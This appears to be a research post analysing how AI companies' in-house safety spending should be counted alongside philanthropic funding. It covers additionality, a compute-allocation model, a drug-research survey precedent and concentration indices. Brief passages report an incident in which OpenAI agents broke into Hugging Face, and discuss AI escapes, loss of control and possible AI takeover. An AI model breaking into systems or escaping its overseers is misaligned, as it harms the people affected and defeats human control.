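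A commenter answered that even a ceremonial job might be worth taking. The commenter argued that people inside can see what the company is doing and report reckless behaviour. Capabilities researchers may also take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who is worried, and the company's internal politics might change. Ellen agreed that whistleblowing was the crux, but doubted that many employees would do it. These benefits would exist even if the research were worthless, so they are a better argument for taking the job than for counting its cost as research funding.

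The reader of Finke's post who saw no value in any of the companies' safety work also thought the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams, because lobbying to shut the companies down would be easier.

This goes too far as a rule for counting. Grant lists include many projects that some experts consider useless or harmful, and analysts don't remove them. An analyst who tested only the companies' work for effectiveness would be comparing the companies' good research with all of the donors' research.

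Leaving out all in-house work would also exclude some government spending. In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers. Independent researchers can't apply for the money spent on those salaries, but few people would deny that it funds safety research.

### The case for a separate column

The main chart in McAleese's overview covers the major grantmakers. The companies appear further down, in a list of "other sources" that also includes academic research and individual donors.

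The best reason to keep the columns apart is that their figures differ so much in quality. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and its grants will eventually be public. Anthropic's safety spending for the same year could be anywhere from about $480 million to $2.0 billion. Adding the two gives $1.5 billion to $3.0 billion, but a reader who sees only the sum can't tell that nearly all of the uncertainty comes from one company's spending on chips. With two columns, the reader can see this and still add the figures.

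The disadvantage is that people quote the big number from the main chart and forget the list further down. Someone who copies only the chart can easily leave out McAleese's warning that its figures are probably too low. A separate column for in-house spending therefore works only if it is beside the grants in the same table and covers the same year.

### Whether the work would have happened anyway

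Additionality, or whether the work would have been done without the money, is a problem for both company and philanthropic spending. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with a simple model. In the model, each AI company has commercial reasons to spend a certain amount on safety. If a donor pays for research that the company would otherwise have needed, the company can spend less, and total safety work hardly changes.

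Suppose a foundation gives $10 million for a new way to stop models from obeying malicious instructions, and AI companies respond by cutting $6 million from their own work on the problem. The field's total spending grows by only $4 million, but an analyst who counts only grants would miss the cut and record an increase of $10 million.

The post's author thinks that this effect was small until recently, because companies had little commercial reason to work on anything relevant to existential risk. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and companies saw that they had more to lose. The author now thinks it is much less useful to fund research that an AI company might produce within a couple of months anyway, and recommends policy advocacy and methods for verifying treaties. The author allows for exceptions, since some companies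 may spend more on existential safety than their commercial interests require, and a donor who trusts a company's motives might be happy to save it money.

A second part of the argument is that preventing small accidents could delay the response to a larger danger. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work and perhaps to regulation. Safety work that prevents such accidents could therefore be useless or even slightly harmful. The author thinks this holds only until AI systems are able to take over the world. After that, a failure would probably not serve as a warning to anyone, and good controls would be very important. The author doesn't know when that point will come but says it could be soon.

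This argument is speculative and relies on governments reacting well to accidents. Even if it is right, it doesn't support leaving out companies in particular, because it applies to any work that makes accidents less likely, whoever pays for it. If anything, a footnote is more critical of donors, because a company that does the work itself at least has to pay for it.

Additionality is also nearly impossible to observe. If a company spends $200 million on safety and would have spent $150 million just to protect its sales, the additional part is $50 million, but only the $200 million could appear in its accounts. It makes more sense to report that total and discuss the motive separately.

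### What safety compute displaces in Gan's model

A company with a fixed stock of chips can't give more of them to safety without taking them from something else. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan's model compares taking the extra compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research.

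The model company starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At this split it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of the AI on the way. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, so the results show what follows from that example and are not forecasts. Two relationships do most of the work:

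**speed of capabilities research ∝ √(research share × total compute)**

**rate of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)**

The first holds only for a given level of AI, because better models also speed up research. If the company halves its research share, its research speed falls to about 71% of what it would have been. It finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay is fairly short because the company's total compute doubles every six months.

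In the second formula, the rate of safety learning is 1 when safety gets its starting share of 5% of compute. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, since the company picks up some of it by studying models it has already released. So even under this formula, only half of the safety learning results from the 5%. Nearly tripling the safety share, to 14.8%, makes learning only 36% faster.

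If the compute for safety work comes from customers, they get less service and capabilities advance on the original schedule. In Gan's main case, a company that raises its safety share from 5% to 14.8% this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service, because knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the remaining danger.

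If the compute comes from capabilities research, each new level of AI arrives later. Safety researchers have longer to prepare for it, but people are also exposed to each dangerous level for longer. In the main case, the benefit of the extra preparation is more than five times the harm from the extra exposure, and a unit of compute taken from capabilities research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

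But slowing research also costs customers something, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. The cheaper source depends on how many of those chips can serve customers:

| Once the research is finished | Risk reduction per unit of lost service, compute from customers | Risk reduction per unit of lost service, compute from capabilities research | Cheaper source |
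| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers can use all the freed chips (95% of compute) | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of them (45% of compute) | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capabilities research |

Customers and capabilities research are equally good sources of compute when customers end up with 63.5% of it. In Gan's main comparison, this threshold ranges from 36.5% to 240%, depending on how quickly the value of extra service diminishes. A threshold above 100% means that capabilities research is always the better source. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would reduce risk more than slowing down.

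The answer also depends on how much compute goes to research. Above a research share of 64%, capabilities research is the cheaper source regardless of how much compute customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. Those figures include free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower. They still suggest that R&D takes more of Anthropic's compute than the half assumed in the estimate of $205 million for its safety compute in 2025. If all of the 62% was R&D, the estimate rises to about $250 million.

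Equal amounts of safety spending can have different effects, which matters when counting it. Two companies might each move $100 million of chip time to safety, one from customers and the other from capabilities research. Both would report $100 million, but only the second would have slowed its capabilities research. A grant doesn't directly have this effect, because a nonprofit that rents chips from a cloud provider takes nothing away from an AI company's research. Gan doesn't compare companies with grantmakers, but the model gives a reason to think that a dollar of in-house compute can sometimes do more than a dollar of grants.

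The model can't show what a company would do by itself, because a regulator in the model decides how to divide the compute and the company has no aims of its own. The commercial argument, however, is entirely about the company's aims.

### How a survey of neglected diseases counts companies

Researchers in global health have dealt with the same accounting problem for years. G-FINDER is an annual survey of spending on new drugs, vaccines and other products for diseases that mostly affect poorer countries. Policy Cures Research used to run it, and Impact Global Health now publishes it. It is useful here only as an example of a counting rule, since malaria research has little in common with AI safety.

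G-FINDER counts what companies spend on their own research. As Policy Cures Research's *2022 G-FINDER Neglected Disease report* (2023) explains, drug companies don't finance their research with grants, so they fill in a different form from everyone else. They report staff numbers, salaries and direct project costs for the relevant programmes. The survey team compares the answers with what it knows of each company's projects and with other companies' staff costs, and queries anything that looks too high. All participants report money they have paid out rather than promised.

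Companies must leave out "soft" figures such as gifts in kind and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Under a similar rule, an AI company would report its spending on salaries and chips. It would probably leave out free access to its models and the revenue it gave up by not renting the chips to customers.

The survey team then pools the answers and publishes one total for multinational drug companies and another for small firms, so that no company reveals its own budget. The results in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) cover 2023:

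| Source | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments and other public bodies | $2,622m | 63% |
| Philanthropy | $929m | 22% |
| Companies | $619m | 15% |
| Total | $4,170m | 100% |

In a second breakdown of the same total, about 76% went from funders to others and 24% paid for the funders' own research. That 24% includes government laboratories as well as companies. G-FINDER therefore counts in-house work but lets readers subtract it, which would reduce the total from $4,170 million to $3,176 million.

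Pooling companies' spending can make an industry look like a single funder. Impact Global Health ranks "industry" this way, behind the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation in 2023. A few years earlier, the drug industry's association, IFPMA (2020), announced that its industry had become the second largest funder, ahead of the Gates Foundation. That was true of the industry as a whole, but it compared many companies with one foundation.

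The survey also has a test that would be hard to apply to AI. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) requires that the market for a product be too small to attract private research. G-FINDER leaves out dengue vaccines, for example, because companies can sell them profitably. A similar test for AI safety would exclude most product safeguards, as the critics of in-house spending want. But it could also make the measured total fall in a year when spending rose. If an accident like the one at Hugging Face gave companies a commercial reason to prevent escapes, research on preventing them would fail the test.

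In the G-FINDER survey, reported spending by small drug companies rose by 22% in 2023, but mostly because new firms had joined. Among firms that took part in both years, spending fell by nearly half. If AI companies start to disclose safety budgets one at a time, the field's reported total will likewise jump with each disclosure, so analysts will need a second series that follows the same companies from year to year.

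### Matching the rule to the question

Official statisticians don't use one measure of R&D for every purpose. Australia, for example, counts by funder in its science budget and by performer in its national R&D survey, according to a research paper from the Parliament of Australia. AI safety totals can follow the same practice. McAleese's figures for 2023 show how the answer changes:

| Question | Treatment of in-house spending | Result for 2023 |
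| --- | --- | --- |
| How much safety work gets done? | Add it to the grants | About $112m |
| How much money can an independent researcher reach? | Leave it out | At most about $80m |
| Who can steer the field? | Show it separately | $80m from three funds, $32m from four companies |

The source of the money doesn't matter when measuring how much safety work is done, so an analyst should add in-house spending to grants and count each dollar once, at the organisation that does the research. A total without the companies would miss some of the largest teams in the field. The combined total will still be an imperfect measure of work, because a company pays more than a nonprofit for the same researcher and because some research makes a model both safer and more capable.

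An independent researcher estimating available funding should use a smaller total that excludes company payrolls but includes programmes like OpenAI's Fast Grants, which outsiders could apply for. Even $80 million overstates the funding available to someone who works alone. McAleese found that the median AI safety grant was $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had about $4.3 million for AI safety in 2023, is the most realistic source for one person with a small project.

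Neither the $112 million total nor the $80 million total shows who can steer the field. The first combines money that a company controls completely with money that a foundation has given away, and the second leaves out four companies that decide what some of the field's best-equipped researchers work on. Staff at a nonprofit that loses a foundation's support can look for another donor and continue the same research, but when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, the company owned the chips and the unpublished results. To show who can steer the field, an analyst has to list each company by name alongside each funder, and count a company's outside grants under whoever chooses the recipients.

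## How counting companies changes measured concentration

Philanthropic donors supplied most of the money for AI safety in 2023, even counting the companies' own spending. The companies may well have spent more than the donors in 2025 and 2026, depending mainly on how much compute OpenAI and Google DeepMind give to safety. The calculations below treat every fund and every company as a separate source.

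### The 2023 figures

McAleese gave a single total of $32 million for four companies. The table divides this total among them in proportion to each company's estimated team cost (the midpoint of its estimated team size times its cost per employee).

| Source | Amount | Share of grants only | Share with companies added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $46m | 57.3% | 41.0% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30m | 37.4% | 26.7% |
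| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3m | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Anthropic | $15.7m | – | 14.0% |
| OpenAI | $7.9m | – | 7.0% |
| Google DeepMind | $5.2m | – | 4.7% |
| Conjecture | $3.1m | – | 2.8% |
| Total (rounded) | $112m | 100% of $80m | 100% of $112m |

The Herfindahl index for the three funds is

0.573² + 0.374² + 0.054² = 0.328 + 0.140 + 0.003 = 0.47

and with the companies it is

0.410² + 0.267² + 0.140² + 0.070² + 0.047² + 0.038² + 0.028² = 0.27

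Counting the companies lowers the concentration index from a level equivalent to 2.1 equal-sized funders to one equivalent to 3.7. The three largest funders' share falls from 100% to 82%, and Anthropic replaces the Long-Term Future Fund in third place. The companies together account for 28% of the total, so donors still contribute far more than they do.

The three funds combined also outspent the four companies at both ends of McAleese's range. The companies' share was 19% if they spent $19 million and 40% if they spent $54 million. At the higher figure, the companies together outspent Open Philanthropy.

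McAleese's formula allows little for compute, but this probably didn't matter much for Anthropic in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending that year at $433 million. Even if all of it went to R&D, and 6% of that to safety, safety compute would come to $26 million. Adding this to the $15.7 million in the table would bring Anthropic to about $42 million, still slightly less than Open Philanthropy.

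The donors' funding also overlaps slightly. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, nearly half of what the fund granted across all its causes. McAleese avoided double counting by subtracting such gifts from Open Philanthropy's total. Attributing the same proportion of the fund's AI grants to Open Philanthropy instead would raise the index for the three funds from 0.47 to 0.50.

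### The current philanthropic total

The table below uses the 2025 figures from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which has the most recent figures for most funders, with two changes. It replaces the bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving with the funder's own figure of $351 million, and it counts only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that went to AI. That share was 86%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post that sorted the fund's 89 recommended organisations by cause area based on their websites.

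| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29.5m | $21m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10m | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3m | $3m |
| Lightcone Commons | – | $20m |
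| BlueDot Impact | – | $4m |
| Total | about $500m | about $1,530m |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems. The Tactical Opportunities Fund pools several donors' money for urgent grants. It hasn't reported what it paid out, so its $10 million figure is a yearly average of the $30 million it has raised.

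The 2026 column is much less certain. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling the rise in its published total between the end of 2025 and June. The $21 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the midpoint of its main round, and the figures for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund repeat the previous column. The OpenAI Foundation is missing because the $250 million the bulletin gives for it also covers pandemics, cybersecurity and young people.

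Both columns leave out some money, because the bulletin omits Coefficient Giving's non-public grants and doesn't list the Future of Life Institute, which received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. They also count some money twice, since Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Neither problem is likely to change who comes first. Without the companies, Coefficient Giving supplied 70% of the 2025 total, the three largest funders supplied 88%, and the index was 0.52.

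### Low and high company estimates

The company figures combine staff and safety compute under the narrow definition. For OpenAI, safety's share of R&D compute is 1% in the low case and 5% in the high case. For Anthropic, it is 3% in the low case, to allow for the possibility that the measured week was unusually high, and 6% in the high case. The Google DeepMind figures are based on guesses about both its compute and its safety share, and the 2026 columns reuse its 2025 compute because there is no better number.

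| Company | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $91m | $528m | $259m | $1,370m |
| Anthropic | $147m | $318m | $454m | $1,400m |
| Google DeepMind | $54m | $786m | $62m | $851m |
| Total | $292m | $1,632m | $775m | $3,621m |

The table uses $4.1 billion for Anthropic's 2025 R&D compute, from Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. Epoch AI took this figure from press reports of what Anthropic spent on training its models, and calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. The $4.1 billion is 60% of the company's compute bill, close to Gan's calculation that 62% went to uses other than serving paying customers.

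Anthropic's share sale documents allow a firmer estimate for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, adds $9.9 billion for the third quarter from an amended filing. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the full-year expense will be about $28.7 billion. Part of that pays for serving customers, so Anthropic can hardly have spent $30 billion on R&D compute alone, although its third-quarter revenue and margin had seemed to allow it. The low case assumes that half of the $28.7 billion, or $14.3 billion, went to R&D. The high case uses Gan's first-half figure of 73%, which may include the expense of serving some free users, and puts R&D at $20.9 billion.

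| Sources counted | Companies' share | Largest source | Top-three share | Herfindahl index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, donors only | – | Coefficient Giving, 70% | 88% | 0.52 |
| 2025, low company case | 37% | Coefficient Giving, 44% | 74% | 0.26 |
| 2025, high company case | 77% | Google DeepMind, 37% | 78% | 0.25 |
| 2026, donors only | – | Coefficient Giving, 65% | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2026, low company case | 34% | Coefficient Giving, 43% | 78% | 0.26 |
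| 2026, high company case | 70% | Anthropic, 27% | 73% | 0.21 |

Counting companies roughly halves the index in every case. But for 2025 the index is almost the same in the low case, where donors supply 63% of the money, as in the high case, where companies supply 77%. Readers therefore can't tell from the index alone which group supplies more.

### The break-even point

How much would a company have to spend on R&D compute before its safety compute alone matched all philanthropic funding? Let P be the philanthropic total, R the company's spending on R&D compute and s the safety share of that compute. The company's safety compute costs s × R, and setting this equal to P gives

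**R = P ÷ s**

If donors give $200 million a year and the safety share is 6%, the break-even point is $200 million ÷ 0.06, or about $3.3 billion. Donors gave very roughly $200 million in 2024, when Coefficient Giving committed $168 million and Longview less than $30 million.

| Philanthropic total | Break-even R&D compute at 6% | Break-even R&D compute at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $80m (2023) | $1.3bn | $2.7bn |
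| $200m (illustration) | $3.3bn | $6.7bn |
| $500m (2025) | $8.3bn | $16.7bn |
| $1,530m (2026, expected) | $26bn | $51bn |

Anthropic's $4.1 billion in 2025 would have been enough to match $200 million in grants, but it was only half of what the company needed to match that year's donors. In 2026 the company is closer, with $14 billion to $21 billion of the $26 billion it would need. OpenAI spent about $8.15 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so it would have almost matched the donors by itself if it had devoted the same share to safety as Anthropic.

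Anthropic's separate figure of about 12%, for AI-led work, can't be used as s because it doesn't give safety's share of all R&D compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D compute that AI-led work used. Even if it were instead safety's share of the compute used for AI-led work, it would leave out the rest of R&D.

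The same formula works for several companies if R is their combined R&D compute. It can also be turned round to find the safety share they would need:

**s = P ÷ R**

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12.25 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Their safety compute therefore matched or exceeded the donors' $500 million if safety made up at least 4.1% of that total. The threshold for 2026 is similar, between 3.3% and 3.9%, because the companies' compute and the donors' budgets have grown at similar rates. Including Google DeepMind would lower these thresholds.

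Company and donor spending on safety may not grow at similar rates for long. Epoch AI found that compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The donors' total also roughly triples between 2025 and 2026, but that increase depends on a few very large pledges, and most of the total comes from Coefficient Giving. If that funder's budget levelled off at $1 billion, the companies could stay ahead while devoting a smaller share of their spending to safety each year.

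### Tests of the companies' lead

Compute makes up about 85% of company spending in both 2025 cases, so a different way of counting could easily erase the companies' lead. The table shows three alternatives.

| What is counted, 2025 | Donors | Companies | Companies' share | Top-three share | Herfindahl index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company staff only, low | $500m | $45m | 8% | 81% | 0.44 |
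| Company staff only, high | $500m | $222m | 31% | 75% | 0.29 |
| Technical research only, low | $250m | $292m | 54% | 76% | 0.22 |
| Technical research only, high | $250m | $1,632m | 87% | 87% | 0.29 |
| Money outsiders can apply for | $500m | $20m | 4% | 85% | 0.48 |

When only staff are counted, donors lead comfortably in both rows. At a full cost of $600,000 each, the companies would need more than 830 safety staff to match $500 million, and Mentat counts only about 373 at four companies. The result is less secure if pay has risen a lot, because at $1.2 million each, about 416 people would be enough. At the costs assumed here, companies overtake donors only when compute is included.

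The comparison is reasonably fair to the companies. The cost per employee includes overheads at about the level of a nonprofit, but the comparison leaves out most of the companies' compute, while grants pay for whatever compute nonprofits use. A company researcher who uses 600 chips has no close equivalent among grant recipients.

The company figures already fit a narrow definition that counts only technical research, but the donors' figures also include grants for security, policy and training newcomers. McAleese's 2025 headcount includes only slightly more people in technical work than in other work, so the table uses the very rough assumption that half of the donors' money paid for technical research.

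On that assumption, the companies lead even in the low case. They would lose that lead if more than 58% of the donors' money went to technical research. If an analyst narrows the definition only for the companies, the donors lead in the low case, so it is important to apply the same definition to both columns.

A broad definition would probably raise the companies' total more than the donors'. If safeguard classifiers at all three companies used as much compute as safety research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and dual-purpose research also used that much, the companies' safety compute in the 2025 low case would triple to about $740 million, well above the donors' $500 million.

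Counting only money that outsiders can apply for removes nearly all of the companies' spending. The $20 million in the table is the full announced size of OpenAI's Fast Grants and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, as if both had paid out everything in 2025. This overstates the companies' contribution, since both programmes began in 2023 and neither was entirely company money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the Packard and McGovern foundations among the AI Safety Fund's supporters.

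The $500 million is also too high, because Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, and an applicant can't count on competing for most of its budget. But even if only a tenth of the donors' money were open to applicants, that $50 million would be two and a half times the companies' $20 million.

### Why a lower index need not mean a more independent field

The Herfindahl index tends to fall when an analyst adds a new source, even a very large one. Suppose the existing sources give a total of T and have an index of H, and a new source gives x. The new index is

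(H × T² + x²) ÷ (T + x)²

Adding a company that spends x lowers the concentration index whenever x is less than 2HT ÷ (1 − H), where H is the index for the donors alone and T is their total spending. For the donors in 2025, H is 0.516 and T is about $500 million, so the limit is about $1.07 billion. A single company could spend twice as much as all the donors combined, supplying two thirds of the field's money, and the index would still fall slightly.

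Antitrust authorities use the index because customers in a market can switch between sellers. A nonprofit that Coefficient Giving turns down can't switch to the money Anthropic spends on its own staff. It has to find funding among the remaining donors, who gave about $150 million in 2025. The relevant index for that nonprofit is the donors-only figure of 0.52, which companies' in-house spending doesn't lower.

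In-house spending means that a researcher who loses a grant may be able to get a job at a company instead, and three competing employers are better than one. But the employer then chooses what the researcher works on, and a critic of AI companies may find all three poor substitutes for a foundation.

The sources are also less separate than they look. Sacra lists Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the investors in Anthropic's first large funding round. Funders linked to these four investors supplied 84% of the philanthropic total in 2025. Treating those funders and Anthropic as one source would raise the index in the low case from 0.26 to 0.54. The investments are a reason to doubt that Anthropic is wholly separate from these funders, but treating them all as one source is extreme, because an early minority investment doesn't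 give anyone control of a company's research budget.

A similar question is whether to count the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI as one source, since their boards mostly overlap. If the Foundation gives the $250 million projected in the bulletin for 2026, and all of it counts as safety funding, the index in the low case is 0.225 with the two counted separately and 0.245 with them combined. The difference is small because neither is a very large source in the low case.

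The three companies could also cut their safety budgets at the same time. They sell similar products to similar customers, so a fall in demand for AI would put pressure on all three. Any donors who hold shares in AI companies would suffer too. Treating the companies as a single source raises the 2025 index to 0.34 in the low case and 0.61 in the high case. This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary years, when the companies compete and set their own priorities, but it better reflects what might happen in a crash.

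### Showing company figures as ranges

The companies' total for 2025 could be anywhere from $292 million to $1,632 million. Using only the midpoint, $962 million, would give the companies 66% of the field's money and suggest that they clearly lead, hiding the possibility that they supply only 37%.

The low case also assumes that all three companies are at the bottom of their ranges, and the high case that all three are at the top. Taking either the low or high value for each company gives eight combinations. The companies outspend the donors in the six where OpenAI, Google DeepMind or both are at their high values. Whether Anthropic is at its low or high value never changes which side is ahead. The combinations aren't equally likely, so six out of eight doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the companies lead.

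The index needs its own range because its highest and lowest values don't necessarily come from the highest and lowest totals. It is 0.26 using the low spending figure for all three companies and 0.25 using the high figure for all three. It rises to 0.33 using the high figure for Google DeepMind and the low figures for the other two, because one source then supplies about half of the money. Across the eight combinations of low and high figures, the index ranges from 0.25 to 0.33 and the companies' share from 37% to 77%.

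Google DeepMind's estimate has the widest range, from $54 million to $786 million. Charting a single value for each source would make this guess look as certain as Coefficient Giving's $351 million. A bar running from the low value to the high one would show the uncertainty, as long as the ends are labeled as assumptions and not as a statistical confidence interval.

If OpenAI disclosed the share of its R&D compute that it spends on safety, the range of estimates for the total would be much narrower. Each percentage point of that compute was worth about $82 million in 2025, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety combined. If Anthropic's share was 6% and Google DeepMind was at its low value, OpenAI would have needed to put about 2% of its R&D compute into safety for the companies to match the donors that year.
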